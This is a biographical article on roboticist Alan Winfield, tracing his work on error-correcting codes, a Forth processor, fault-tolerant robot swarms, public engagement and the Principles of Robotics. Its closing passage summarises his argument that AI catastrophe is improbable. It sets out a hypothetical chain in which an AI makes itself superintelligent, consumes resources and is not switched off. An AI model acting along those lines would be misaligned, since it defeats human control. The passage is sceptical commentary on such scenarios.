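# Alan Winfield: from communications engineering to Professor of Robot Ethics

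## Hull: error-correcting codes, a Forth processor and a company, 1974–1992

Alan Winfield (born 1956) is a British engineer and Professor Emeritus of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England, Bristol (UWE Bristol). He studied electronic engineering at the University of Hull from 1974, lectured there from 1981, and left in 1984 to run a computer company he had founded with his doctoral supervisor. In 1992 he moved to UWE Bristol as Hewlett-Packard Professor of Electronic Engineering. A year later he and two colleagues started the group that grew into the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where he worked on swarms of simple robots. From 2006 he led publicly funded projects to explain robotics and discuss it with the public, and from 2009 to 2016 he directed the university's Science Communication Unit. He began working in earnest on robot ethics, the study of how people should design,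 use and govern robots, around 2010, when he helped draft a set of principles for two British research councils. He later chaired the working group behind a 2021 technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

Peter Asaro interviewed Winfield in March 2013 for an oral history of robotics by the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Winfield (2015), in *My contribution to an Oral History of Robotics*, called it a privilege to appear alongside "the properly famous roboticists". He said in the Science Museum's *In Interview* (2011) that robots had always fascinated him but that he did not actively study them until he reached Bristol. At Hull he studied how to get data through a noisy channel intact.

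### The thesis: decoding as a search

After his first degree, Winfield won a scholarship from the Science and Engineering Research Council, then the main public funder of British engineering research, for a doctorate in information theory under Rodney Goodman. He received the PhD in 1984, three years into his lectureship, for a thesis entitled "Maximum-Likelihood Sequential Decoding of Convolutional Error-Correcting Codes".

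An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. Some codes divide the message into blocks and protect each block separately. A convolutional code works on a continuous stream instead, and its output at any moment depends on the newest message bit and a few bits before it. The standard textbook encoder stores three bits, the newest and the two before it, and sends two bits for every one that arrives. The first bit sent is 1 if an odd number of the three stored bits are 1. The second applies the same test to only the newest and oldest stored bits. Engineers write these two rules as the "generators" 111 and 101, where a 1 marks a bit included in the test.

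Starting from a memory full of zeros, the message 1011 goes through the encoder like this:

| Message bit | Memory, newest bit first | First output (111) | Second output (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 |

The transmitter therefore sends 11 10 00 01. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 11 00 00 01. None of the sixteen possible four-bit messages produces that sequence, so the receiver has to decide which one the sender most likely meant.

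Maximum-likelihood decoding chooses the message under which the received bits are most probable. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability *p*, a candidate that differs from the received sequence in *d* of the eight places has likelihood *p*^*d* × (1 − *p*)^(8 − *d*). When *p* is below one half, this shrinks as *d* grows, so the most likely message is the one whose encoding differs in the fewest places. The true message, 1011, encodes as 11 10 00 01, which differs from the received sequence in one place. The message 1110 encodes as 11 01 10 01, which differs in two, and all the others differ in at least three. The decoder therefore recovers 1011, which is nine times as likely as 1110 if the channel corrupts one bit in ten.

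Comparing sixteen candidates is easy, but every extra message bit doubles their number, and a hundred-bit message has about 10^30. One way to avoid comparing them all is the Viterbi algorithm, which Andrew Viterbi published in 1967. When several paths leave the encoder with the same memory contents, the algorithm keeps the best and discards the rest. For a given encoder, the work per message bit is constant, but it doubles with each bit added to the encoder's memory, and the codes that correct errors best have long memories.

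A sequential decoder instead treats the possible messages as a branching tree, follows the most promising branch, and goes back only if later bits make that branch look less likely than another. In the example, the first received pair is 11. A message starting with 1 would have produced 11, while one starting with 0 would have produced 00, which is two bits off, so the decoder sets 0 aside and continues from 1. The second pair, 00, contains the error. The two possible continuations, 10 and 11, would have produced 10 and 01 as the second pair, each one bit off, so they tie. If the decoder tries 10 first, it can match the last two pairs exactly by choosing 1 for both the third and fourth message bits. It arrives at 1011 with a total distance of one, after working out eight of the tree's thirty branches.

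Distance along a path never falls. Every path the decoder set aside had already collected a distance of at least one, so none of them can finish ahead of 1011. One more step along the tied path raises its distance to two, which rules out a draw. The search can therefore skip most of the tree and still find the maximum-likelihood answer. Many sequential decoders lack this guarantee because they score paths in a way that favours longer ones, which reduces backtracking but sometimes accepts a path that is good but not the best. The maximum-likelihood sequential decoding in Winfield's title is more demanding, and the amount of computation it needs varies with the noise. On a clean channel the decoder runs almost straight to the end, but in a burst of errors it can spend a very long time searching abandoned branches.

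The last message bit is more vulnerable to noise because the encoder stops before that bit can affect later output. If noise had turned the final pair from 01 into 00, the received bits would have been one bit away from the encodings of both 1011 and 1010. Transmitters therefore push two zeros through the encoder after the message. Any two encodings then differ in at least five places, so the decoder can correct any two flipped bits.

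### *The Complete Forth*

During his lectureship Winfield also wrote a programming textbook, *The Complete Forth* (Winfield, 1983). Forth dated from the early 1970s, when it was used for scientific applications, and had only recently become widely available on microcomputers. Winfield credited its invention to Charles Moore and Elizabeth Rather. The book is written for readers who know some BASIC, the usual language of home computers at the time, and shows BASIC and Forth side by side where possible.

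Forth does its arithmetic on a stack, a store in which the last number in is the first out. Winfield compared it to the spring-loaded plate dispensers in cafeterias. Typing a number pushes it onto the stack. An operator such as `+` takes the top two numbers off, combines them and puts the result back. The operator therefore has to come after its numbers, in what logicians call reverse Polish notation, and the sum (1 × 2) + (3 × 4) becomes `1 2 * 3 4 * +`. Winfield traced its progress step by step:

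| Input | `1` | `2` | `*` | `3` | `4` | `*` | `+` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top at the right | 1 | 1 2 | 2 | 2 3 | 2 3 4 | 2 12 | 14 |

The result of the first multiplication stays at the bottom of the stack until the addition uses it. There are no brackets or rules of precedence, so the computer can act on each symbol as it comes, which makes the arithmetic quick to execute.

A Forth programmer works by adding words to the language. In the book's opening example, a word called `month` prints a calendar for one month, and a second word, `year`, runs `month` twelve times. Typing `1982 year` puts 1982 on the stack, which `year` uses as its input. The programmer can test each word at the keyboard before using it to build the next. A whole Forth system fitted in under 16 kilobytes. Winfield acknowledged that the notation was back-to-front, that Forth relied on whole numbers,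 and that programmers raised on Pascal or BASIC, like himself, had to learn a new way of thinking.

He was more optimistic about speed, writing that Forth could match compiled Pascal and run more than ten times faster than interpreted BASIC. Pountain (1985), in *RISCy Business*, a magazine survey of new processors, agreed that Forth was many times faster than BASIC but put it at five to ten times slower than C, which compiles directly into the processor's instructions. Forth instead compiles each word into a list of pointers to other words, known as threaded code, which an ordinary processor has to work through in software. It also has to imitate the stack, which its circuits do not provide. Pountain, who rated Winfield's textbook among the best on the language, wrote that he "was not satisfied for long with purely software solutions".

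### A processor built around the stack

The machine that he and Goodman designed puts the stack inside the processor. *Data processing system* (Winfield and Goodman, 1990, US patent 4,974,157) explains the problem with conventional computers using the sum *x* + *y* as an example. A conventional computer keeps its stack in main memory, away from the arithmetic unit. It pushes *x* and then *y* onto the stack, fetches *y* and then *x* into separate registers, adds them, and pushes the result onto the stack. A single addition therefore requires five transfers, each with its own instruction.

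To remedy this, they permanently connected the two inputs of the arithmetic unit to the top two positions of the stack, and its output to the top position. As soon as the program has pushed *x* and *y*, both numbers are at the inputs. The unit adds them, and the sum appears on top of the stack, ready for the next operation.

They gave the processor a second stack for subroutine calls. When a program calls a subroutine, it must store the address to which it will return, and on a machine with one stack that address lands on top of the numbers the subroutine needs. A separate stack for addresses keeps them out of the way. It also mattered for speed. Winfield and Goodman reckoned that an average program on a conventional processor spent a quarter of its running time entering and leaving subroutines, and Forth programs, which consist of words calling other words, make such calls even more often.

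The patent describes a working 16-bit version, the MF1600, built from about seventy standard logic chips on one circuit board and running at 20 million cycles a second. Most arithmetic took three cycles, which gives the stated top speed of 6.66 million instructions a second. The inventors compared it with the Motorola 68000, a leading microprocessor of the day, which took twenty-four cycles to add the top two numbers on a stack. Switching between tasks took the MF1600 five microseconds, because it had only two stack pointers to save. A 68000 running a commercial operating system took 140 microseconds.

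These are the inventors' own figures, and the eightfold gap for addition comes from an operation they chose to suit their design. A 68000 program that keeps its numbers in registers can add them in four cycles, as they concede in the patent, and most of the advantage in cycle counts then disappears. The gain was real for languages that use a stack constantly, as Forth does more than any other. Oddly, Winfield and Goodman pitched the invention at C, Pascal and Algol, but its Forth ancestry shows in the circuit description, where the example instructions include the Forth words `PICK` and `?BRANCH`.

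Pountain described the machine, under the name MF16LP, as Forth implemented directly in hardware. Its instructions were the basic Forth words, such as `DUP` (copy the top number) and `SWAP` (exchange the top two). Thirty-nine of them were enough for a complete Forth system, and the designers added about ten more for efficiency. The first prototype still needed explicit call and return instructions to step through threaded code. Winfield then found a way to build the threading into the circuits so that it took no extra time. One half of the processor fetched and unravelled the next word while the other half was still calculating, and each half had its own stack.

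The processor ran at six million instructions a second. Pountain compared it with two other British designs with small instruction sets: Acorn's first ARM chip, at three million, and the Inmos transputer, at five to ten million. These comparisons are rough, since one instruction on one machine may do the work of several on another. Still, the company reached this speed with off-the-shelf parts, while Acorn and Inmos used custom silicon. A single-chip version was being designed, and Pountain expected it to exceed ten million comfortably. He also noted that the American firm Novix already had a competing Forth chip of similar power, designed by Charles Moore himself.

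### Metaforth, Advanced Processor Design, APD

Winfield resigned his lectureship in 1984 to bring the processor to market, and he and Goodman founded Metaforth Computer Systems Ltd in Hull. Pountain reported that the MF16LP was starting manufacture by December 1985. The two men first applied for a patent in Britain, on 6 February 1986 according to the European Patent Office's *A data processing system* (1989). The American patent followed in November 1990, when its owner was Advanced Processor Design Limited, also of Hull, and Goodman's address was in Altadena, California.

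Later accounts omit the name Metaforth and give different names in its place. In the first version of *Alan Winfield*, a profile for the I'm a Scientist website, Winfield wrote that he had left the university to lead a start-up called Advanced Processor Design, or APD. The later version calls it APD Communications Ltd, as does UWE Bristol's staff biography, *Alan Winfield*. All three date the start-up to 1984. The simplest reading is that one company had three successive names, with the second in use by 1990 and the third applied retrospectively to its founding.

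The company's final name, APD Communications, fits what the business became. In a press notice, the company traced its origin to two Hull academics in 1984 and its reputation to a real-time bus-tracking system delivered in the 1980s, which it called the first in the world. It did not mention a processor. The company later engineered a communications network for the Channel Tunnel that linked the British and French sides and reached inside the tunnel. The programme notes to BBC Radio 4's *Alan Winfield on Robots* (2017) list under Metaforth both the computer that ran Forth directly and secure radio systems for the police and the Channel Tunnel. It is uncertain how much of the tunnel work Winfield oversaw, because he had moved to Bristol before the tunnel opened in 1994.

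Police control rooms became the company's main market. According to BusinessCloud's *Yorkshire tech firm acquired by global corporation* (2019), more than two thirds of British police forces used its software by January 2019, when Northgate Public Services, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm NEC, bought the company.

Winfield had long since given up running APD. Both versions of his profile and the UWE Bristol biography date his departure to 1992. AI Tool Guru's *Alan Winfield*, an entry in an online directory, gives 1991, and his remark to the Science Museum in 2011 that he had come to Bristol "20 years ago" points loosely to the same year. The 1992 date is better supported, because he gives it explicitly and his employer gives it too. In the earlier profile, written nearly two decades after the move, he mentioned that he still had a small part-time role at APD.

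## Bristol: a robotics laboratory and its swarms, from 1992

In 1993, a year after taking up his chair, Winfield started the Intelligent Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which he built up with Chris Melhuish, Tony Pipe and Owen Holland. By May 2005, when he last updated his university web page, he was also Associate Dean for research in the faculty covering computing, engineering and mathematics. The laboratory's old website has pictures of a room for ant research, an arena for flying blimps and an asteroid lander.

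In 2005 the University of Bristol joined UWE as a partner, and the laboratory became the Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL). In *UK's largest robot labs to open in Bristol*, the University of Bristol named Melhuish as director and said the laboratory would have more than fifty researchers in new premises in 2006. *Bristol Robotics Laboratory*, an entry in the online industry directory Expo21XX, dates the launch to December 2005 and lists the funding council for English universities as a third backer. BRL now has more than 450 academics, researchers and industry staff, according to its *About us* page.

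### A robot on the network

Winfield brought his background in communications to the laboratory with the LinuxBot, a miniature wheeled robot carrying a small PC and a wireless network card. IAS Lab's *The LinuxBot* introduces it as a "Wireless Web-server on Wheels". Researchers could log in from any networked computer in the building, write and compile a program on the robot itself, and fetch web pages from it while it steered away from walls. It had a 25 MHz processor and 4 megabytes of memory. The builders chose this modest hardware because a robot has to carry its own battery, so calculations per unit of energy mattered more than speed.

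Winfield and Holland (2000), in *The application of wireless local area network technology*, explained why they used internet protocols for the radio link. Unlike the codes Winfield had studied at Hull, TCP, the internet's transmission protocol, handles lost or damaged data by having the sender transmit it again. The robot programmer therefore did not need to invent a reliable radio protocol and could send a motor instruction as a short string of digits, without a checksum or acknowledgement.

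In this first version, a desktop computer sent the robots commands, although the laboratory's main interest was in swarms, which have no central controller. In The Engineer's *Hive hopes*, Winfield contrasted a swarm with robots that weld a car body under a conventional chain of command. Each robot in a swarm follows rules about its neighbours and immediate surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions.

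### Keeping a swarm together

A group of robots in open space will scatter unless something holds it together. Julien Nembrini, who completed his doctorate at UWE in 2004, worked with Winfield on keeping robots together using only radio. Their robots had no map or compass and could not measure where their neighbours were. In *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, Nembrini and Winfield took advantage of short radio range, because a robot that receives another's message must be close to it.

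With two robots, each drives forward and broadcasts at regular intervals. When one stops receiving the other's messages, it turns 180 degrees, and once contact resumes it picks a new heading at random. Both have to turn back because they travel at the same speed, and one could otherwise chase the other forever. The pair wanders about but stays close together.

In a larger group, robots that react to every lost contact bunch into a tight clump. Nembrini and Winfield first tried having each robot turn back only when its number of neighbours fell below a threshold. In simulation, the swarm stayed connected in 85% of runs with 20 robots, but in only 66% with 60. The swarm could split because a robot with plenty of neighbours would ignore the loss of one, even if that contact was the only link between two halves of the swarm.

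Their solution was to have each robot share its list of neighbours. In every cycle, a robot goes through these steps:

1. It broadcasts its identity number and the identity numbers of its neighbours.
2. It compares its present neighbours with those of the previous cycle and picks out any that have disappeared.
3. For each missing robot, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still have that robot on their lists.
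4. If the count for any missing robot is no higher than a fixed threshold, β, it turns through 180 degrees.
5. If it has no reason to turn back and has gained neighbours, it chooses a new heading at random. Otherwise it carries straight on.

If robot A loses contact with B while A's other neighbours, C and D, are both still in touch with B, the count is two. A turns back if β is set to 2, but drives on if β is set to 1, because two other routes still connect it to B. If neither C nor D were in touch with B, the count would be zero and A would turn back at either setting. The rule thus protects the links with the fewest alternatives, without any robot knowing the whole network. Messages travel only to immediate neighbours, so the radio traffic each robot handles does not grow with the swarm. Collision avoidance overrides the rule whenever an obstacle is near.

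In simulation, a β of 2 was enough to keep swarms together, and connectivity no longer fell as they grew. Raising β drew the robots closer, so it controlled how much ground the swarm covered. Nembrini and Winfield then added a light sensor that registered only whether a beacon was visible. Robots in the light reacted to every lost contact with one another, as though β were infinite, while those in the shadow of others kept the normal setting. This difference pulled the whole swarm towards the beacon, although no single robot could tell where the beacon was. The swarm moved very slowly, covering at best about a twenty-fifth of the distance a lone robot could have driven in a straight line.

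The trials with seven real LinuxBots were much less successful. The robots' radios reached several hundred metres, much too far for the experiment, so the researchers measured the distances between robots by infra-red and allowed messages only within about 1.2 metres. Runs typically ended after two minutes because robots had drifted away. The main cause was interference between the infra-red sensors for avoiding obstacles, which made robots swerve to avoid obstacles that weren't there. Changing β still altered how closely the robots kept together, but Nembrini and Winfield accepted that they had not conclusively shown that the algorithm kept the real swarm connected.

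### The case for dependable swarms

A swarm that works in the laboratory is still hard to certify for use outside it. An engineer has to show that the system will do the right thing and, which is harder, that it will not do the wrong thing. In a swarm, the behaviour that needs checking is not written in any robot's program. Winfield was already interested in such guarantees and had worked with Chris Harper on mathematical proofs of stability for robots controlled by combinations of simple behaviours.

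In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argued that a dependable swarm should in principle be no harder to validate than any other complex system, though a critic might call the idea a contradiction in terms. Swarms also have features that safety engineers value: no central component can bring everything down, each robot has few rules to analyse, and there are many robots to spare. Winfield and Nembrini, who restated the argument in *Safety in Numbers* (2005), conceded that design errors at the level of the whole swarm were much harder to analyse than errors in one robot. "Swarm engineering" meant holding swarms to high standards of design, analysis and testing. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini acknowledged that most of the tools for this did not yet exist and set out a programme for developing them.

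*Safety in Numbers* was a step in that programme. It used the example of the wireless swarm, whose job was to surround a beacon as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults a robot could develop: in its motors, radio, avoidance sensors, beacon sensor or control system, or in everything at once. They then considered how each would affect five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and moving towards the beacon. Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect, nine had a minor one and six were potentially serious.

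All six serious cases involved a robot that could not move but whose radio still worked. Its neighbours still treated it as a member of the swarm and turned back when they lost contact with it, so it anchored them. A robot that had failed completely was only an obstacle to drive around.

Winfield and Nembrini nevertheless concluded that a swarm's fault tolerance "comes for free", although a calculation in the same paper suggested that a swarm becomes less reliable once it grows beyond a certain size. If each robot has a probability *p* of motor failure and *q* of total failure, they put the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots at (1 − *p*)^*N* − *q*^*N*. The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, which shrinks as the swarm grows, and the second is the chance that every robot has failed completely. With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.1, the most reliable swarm has only three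 or four robots. The formula is crude because it assumes that one anchor makes the whole swarm fail and that one working robot is otherwise enough.

### Why a half-failed robot is worse than a dead one

Jan Dyre Bjerknes, who took his doctorate at UWE in 2010, tested the matter with real robots. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, he and Winfield used ten e-pucks, small robots designed for teaching, which had to travel as a group to an infra-red beacon. These robots used infra-red instead of radio to stay together. Each flashed its own light, and if a robot had not had to avoid another for 2.5 seconds, it turned towards the flashes around it. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this small difference moved the group forward. The effect required at least five robots.

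Bjerknes and Winfield considered three kinds of failure: a robot could fail completely, lose its infra-red sensors, or lose its motors while everything else kept working. Robots with failed sensors slowed the group but did not stop it reaching the beacon. For the failures that left a robot immobile, they measured how long the rest took to get clear of it, which they called the swarm's "self-repair time". They did ten runs of each kind.

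| Failed robots | Mean time to get clear (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failure caused no delay | 328 |
| One completely dead | 387 |
| Two completely dead | 453 |
| One with dead motors only | 879 |
| Two with dead motors only | 1,279, in the six runs that reached the beacon |

A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which was less than the normal variation between runs. The delay was more than nine minutes when only a robot's motors failed, because the robot went on flashing, its neighbours still turned towards it, and the swarm had to pull free of it. Sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the broken one. When two robots lost their motors at once, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten.

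To find out what this meant for larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield began with a standard reliability model, in which a system of *N* parts works as long as at least *k* of them do. They took eight hours as the average time before a robot fails, from a two-year study of thirteen robots by other researchers. The chance that one robot is still working after *t* hours is then *r* = e^(−*t*/8), and the chance that at least *k* out of *N* are working is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *N*, of

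C(*N*, *i*) × *r*^*i* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − *i*)

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* robots from *N*. For ten robots, of which five must work, this gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 84% after four hours and 29% after eight. The swarm moved at 12.4 centimetres a minute, so it would cover about twelve metres in the first 100 minutes.

The calculation assumes that five robots are always enough, which would mean that adding more can only help. It leaves out the time the swarm spends getting away from each failure, and failures become more frequent as robots are added. If each robot fails once in eight hours on average, ten robots produce a failure every 48 minutes and a hundred produce one about every five minutes.

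A larger swarm also takes longer to escape a failed robot. Its diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, *N*, so it has further to go, and its speed falls by the same factor. The escape time is therefore proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one with dead motors, or 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm. From the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that a swarm could cope with failures in up to a tenth of its members.

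Ten robots need about 15 minutes to escape a failure and have an average of 48 minutes before the next. Forty need 59 minutes, during which between four and five robots fail on average. The swarm can tolerate only four failures, so its reliability is about one half. A hundred robots would need nearly two and a half hours, and about 26 would fail in that time. The number of failures during an escape rises roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number the swarm can tolerate rises only in proportion to its size. Longer-lasting robots allow a larger swarm before this becomes a problem. If each lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

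The exact sizes depend on bold assumptions. Every failure in the model is of the worst kind, and the one-in-ten tolerance comes only from trials with ten robots. The result applies to tasks that need teamwork, since losing some robots matters less when each can do the whole job alone. Bjerknes and Winfield replied that a single counterexample was enough to refute the general belief that swarms are automatically robust and scalable, and their task provides one.

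Winfield had helped to spread this belief, telling The Engineer that if a system stopped working with a very large number of robots, its designers were probably doing something wrong. But in *Why large robot swarms (and maybe also multi-cellular life) need immune systems*, Winfield (2010) reported telling a robotics conference, "sorry guys, that assumption is seriously incorrect". He argued that even a swarm of a hundred robots would almost certainly fail unless healthy robots could identify and disable faulty ones. He suspected that animals evolved immune systems for the same reason, since a cell can also malfunction without dying. When a reader suggested that broken robots could signal that they were faulty, he pointed out that the signal might fail too. He thought it more robust for robots to learn what normal behaviour looks like and watch one another for departures from it.

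Symbrion, a European Union project with teams at ten universities in five countries, set out to build such a defence. Its robots were to link up physically into an "artificial organism" that shared energy and computing power, with an immune response to neutralise any member that had gone wrong. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested an earlier intervention, in which a swarm dealt with gradual wear before it hindered the task. In almost all the tests, this did as well as or better than waiting for a fault to appear.

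### Foraging, imitation and evolution

Trials with real robots are slow, so Winfield also wanted equations that could predict how changing one robot's rules would alter the whole swarm. He worked on such equations for the wireless swarm with Wenguo Liu, Nembrini and Alcherio Martinoli in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*. In 2010 he and Liu published a model of foraging, in which robots leave a nest to collect items representing food. Searching uses energy, and too many searchers get in each other's way, so each robot adjusts how long it searches and rests according to its own success, its collisions and its nestmates' success. The equations track the average number of robots searching, carrying food home or resting, without following any individual. After checking the predictions against simulations, Liu and Winfield used an automated search to find the settings that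 brought in the most energy. Winfield (2015) presented this work and the reliability study as his two main cases of swarm engineering in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, a lecture at the University of York.

Winfield had a second motive for building robots. In a short biography for the website Robohub, he called robotics "both engineering and experimental philosophy". The clearest example is the artificial culture project, which he led with colleagues from fields including philosophy, social science and art history. *The Emergence of Artificial Culture in Robot Societies*, the project's description, concerns how culture could first arise in a group of social animals. The team proposed to investigate this by giving robots some simple behaviours and leaving them to interact.

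The robots, which the team called Copybots, took turns performing a sequence of movements and watching and imitating one another. Winfield and Mehmet Erbas, then a doctoral student at UWE, explained in 2011 that no copy was perfect because the sensors were noisy and a robot had to infer from what it saw which motor actions would reproduce the movement. A later robot could copy the copy, so errors passed down the generations. In one result, which Winfield described in Robohub's *Evolving robot swarm behaviour suggests forgetting may be important to cultural evolution*, a very poor copy happened to be followed by several accurate ones, and the mistake became established as a new tradition. Noise, which Winfield had tried to correct at Hull, was the source of novelty in these experiments. In *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore reviewed more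 than ten years of the experiments and extended the work to robots that tell each other stories.

Winfield, who was also a visiting professor in York's Department of Electronics, joined researchers from York, Edinburgh Napier University and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on Autonomous Robot Evolution, a project to evolve robots' bodies and controllers together. They planned to print and assemble the robots by machine, test them in the real world, and use the more successful designs to produce the next generation.

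## Public engagement: Walking with Robots, the EPSRC fellowship and the argument about AI

In 2006 Winfield launched Walking with Robots, a programme of public events with three years of funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). He led it with Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, Frank Burnet of UWE's Science Communication Unit, and Owen Holland, who had moved to the University of Essex.

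The organisers billed the London launch party as "possibly the largest ever gathering of humans and robots". Each researcher had to bring a robot "friend", and Winfield brought three. He told Times Higher Education that he wanted to raise the profile of science and engineering and to explore how far intelligent robots would become part of society, beginning with the moral questions.

Among the events that followed, UWE Bristol's *Walking with Robots* lists a debate on robot rights at the Dana Centre, a display of land, sea and air robots at Aberystwyth bandstand, and a two-day conference at which 16- to 19-year-olds gave their views on robotics research. In 2008 a parliamentary seminar, with robots present, briefed 130 parliamentarians and roboticists. The programme also trained young researchers to talk to the public.

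Over the three years, researchers from about fifteen universities and engineers from companies took part in more than 170 events, which reached at least 60,000 people. Families made up 58% of the audience. UWE Bristol also cites "over 100 separate events", perhaps because the higher number includes repeat performances. The average audience was about 350, but 42 events at the 2009 Manchester Science Festival drew only about 4,000 people in total, so some of the others must have been very large. In 2010 the Royal Academy of Engineering gave the project its Rooke Medal for promoting engineering to the public.

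Attendance figures count a child who watched a robot for five minutes the same as a student who argued about its rights for an hour, so they cannot measure what people got from an event. They also don't record whether the roboticists learned anything from the public, or whether the visitors were already keen on robots.

Clare Wilkinson and colleagues at UWE studied the events more closely in Talking Robots, which ended in August 2008. According to UWE Bristol's *Talking robots*, they observed eleven events with an estimated 500 people, some run by Walking with Robots and some by other organisations. They also interviewed 61 participants, including presenters, experts and audience members. They used framework analysis, which involved reading the transcripts closely, choosing themes, labelling each passage by theme, charting the passages to compare speakers, and interpreting the patterns.

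Interviewing both presenters and audience members can reveal when presenters think they are holding a conversation while the audience thinks it is hearing a lecture. But 61 interviews cannot show how many of the 60,000 visitors changed their minds, or for how long. The study was also not fully independent, because Winfield and Burnet sat on its advisory group.

In 2009 EPSRC awarded Winfield a Senior Media Fellowship, which supported his work with the press and the public. He also became director of the Science Communication Unit that year. By the time his popular book *Robotics: A Very Short Introduction* came out in 2012, he had also helped write rules for his profession.

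### Laws for roboticists

In September 2010 about 25 people met at a hotel in the New Forest to discuss the ethical, legal and social issues of robotics. The group included roboticists, lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and scholars of the arts. EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council organised the meeting, which grew out of an EPSRC panel discussion the year before. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a blog post from the hotel, Winfield (2010) wrote that he had always insisted that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had "no value whatsoever". He had to revise that opinion that day, because the group had used them as a starting point for five laws of its own.

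Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who was also there, gave a less tidy account in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). She recalled that the councils had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The organisers told them that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, which would seriously threaten the economy. By her account, the government wanted to draw attention away from people promoting fear of robots in the media. The participants themselves added the points that robots are not responsible under the law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do.

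The lawyer Lilian Edwards sketched three rules, and a small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson added two more. The councils published the results online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, the first formal publication, gave a legal and a plain version of each rule. The first three are corrections of Asimov's laws:

| Asimov's law for robots | Principle for people |
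|---|---|
| Do not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm | Do not design robots solely or mainly as weapons, except for national security |
| Obey human orders, unless this breaks the first law | Design and operate robots to comply with the law and with rights such as privacy |
| Protect your own existence, unless this breaks the first two laws | Design robots, like other products, to be safe and secure |
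| None | Do not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users; make it plain that a robot is a machine |
| None | Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot |

Boden and colleagues gave practical reasons for abandoning Asimov's laws. A robot cannot know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and even people are often confused about what an order means. Their main objection was that his laws make the robot responsible for behaving well. If a care robot knocks over a patient, it has broken one of Asimov's laws, but an investigator following the Principles asks whether the manufacturer made it safe, whether the owner supervised it, and whether someone modified it. Several people may be to blame, but never the robot. The group suggested a register of robots, like Britain's register of cars, to help an injured person start finding out who is responsible.

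The wording involved compromises. According to Bryson, most of those present would have liked to rule out killer robots altogether, but armed forces already used robots as weapons, and the group did not want to open with a rule everyone knew was false. It deleted a clause that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots. The fourth principle took the longest to phrase, because a toy that seems somewhat intelligent can comfort a lonely person. The group settled for a right to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the machine really is.

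The rules came with seven messages to fellow roboticists. One was a promise to contact the journalist on seeing an erroneous story about robots. Winfield had taken on much the same job with his media fellowship.

Tony Prescott, a roboticist at Sheffield, objected to the claim that robots are "just tools". In *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017), he accepted that this was true of most robots at the time, but argued that new kinds would combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities. He also pointed to evidence that people treat robots as more than tools even when they can plainly see the machinery. If so, the transparency that the fourth principle requires will not prevent attachment.

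Bryson's commentary replies to this type of objection, though it does not name Prescott. She argued that people design robots and can decide what to put into them. She also argued that because robots are property and owning a person is wrong, nobody should manufacture a robot that is a person. If a new kind of machine did appear, telling users about its nature would still satisfy the fourth principle. This is a good answer to the worry about what robots might become, because the Principles are rules about what to build and sell, but it deals less well with the evidence about users, who may grow attached to a robot that nobody designed to be a person. Bryson regarded the need for deception as a question for experiment, but she doubted that a robot had to deceive people to engage their emotions, since people become attached to characters they know are fictional.

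In April 2016 Winfield, Bryson and Sharkey helped to organise a workshop, chaired by Prescott, to reconsider the Principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, reported that the participants voted on fourteen proposed changes and reflections, adopted nine, and agreed unanimously that the Principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". The version published the following year still kept the 2011 text. By then the Principles had contributed to a British standard on robot ethics.

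### Frankenstein and the off switch

Winfield had many erroneous stories to correct. In Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he described a 2009 call from a journalist who asked whether he was surprised that an association of AI researchers was meeting to discuss robot ethics. He said no, and they agreed that it was a rather dull story. That Sunday the headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and he spent the next two days on the radio explaining that scientists had no such fear.

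He made his fullest case against such fears in the *Observer* in August 2014. Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, took issue with "doomsayers" who expected machines to grow ever cleverer until they reached a "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people and rapidly improves itself, with unforeseeable consequences. He argued that a catastrophe would require five things to happen in turn:

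1. People build an AI equal to a human being.
2. The AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It uses this understanding to make itself superintelligent.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield thought this improbable, though not impossible. The article's summary line, which Robohub reprinted, was that people need to be cautious "but can maintain control".

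If all five steps are necessary, the chance of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. That chance is about 3% if each step has a probability of 50%, but 59% if each has a probability of 90%. The number of steps is therefore reassuring only if some of them are unlikely and catastrophe can't happen another way.

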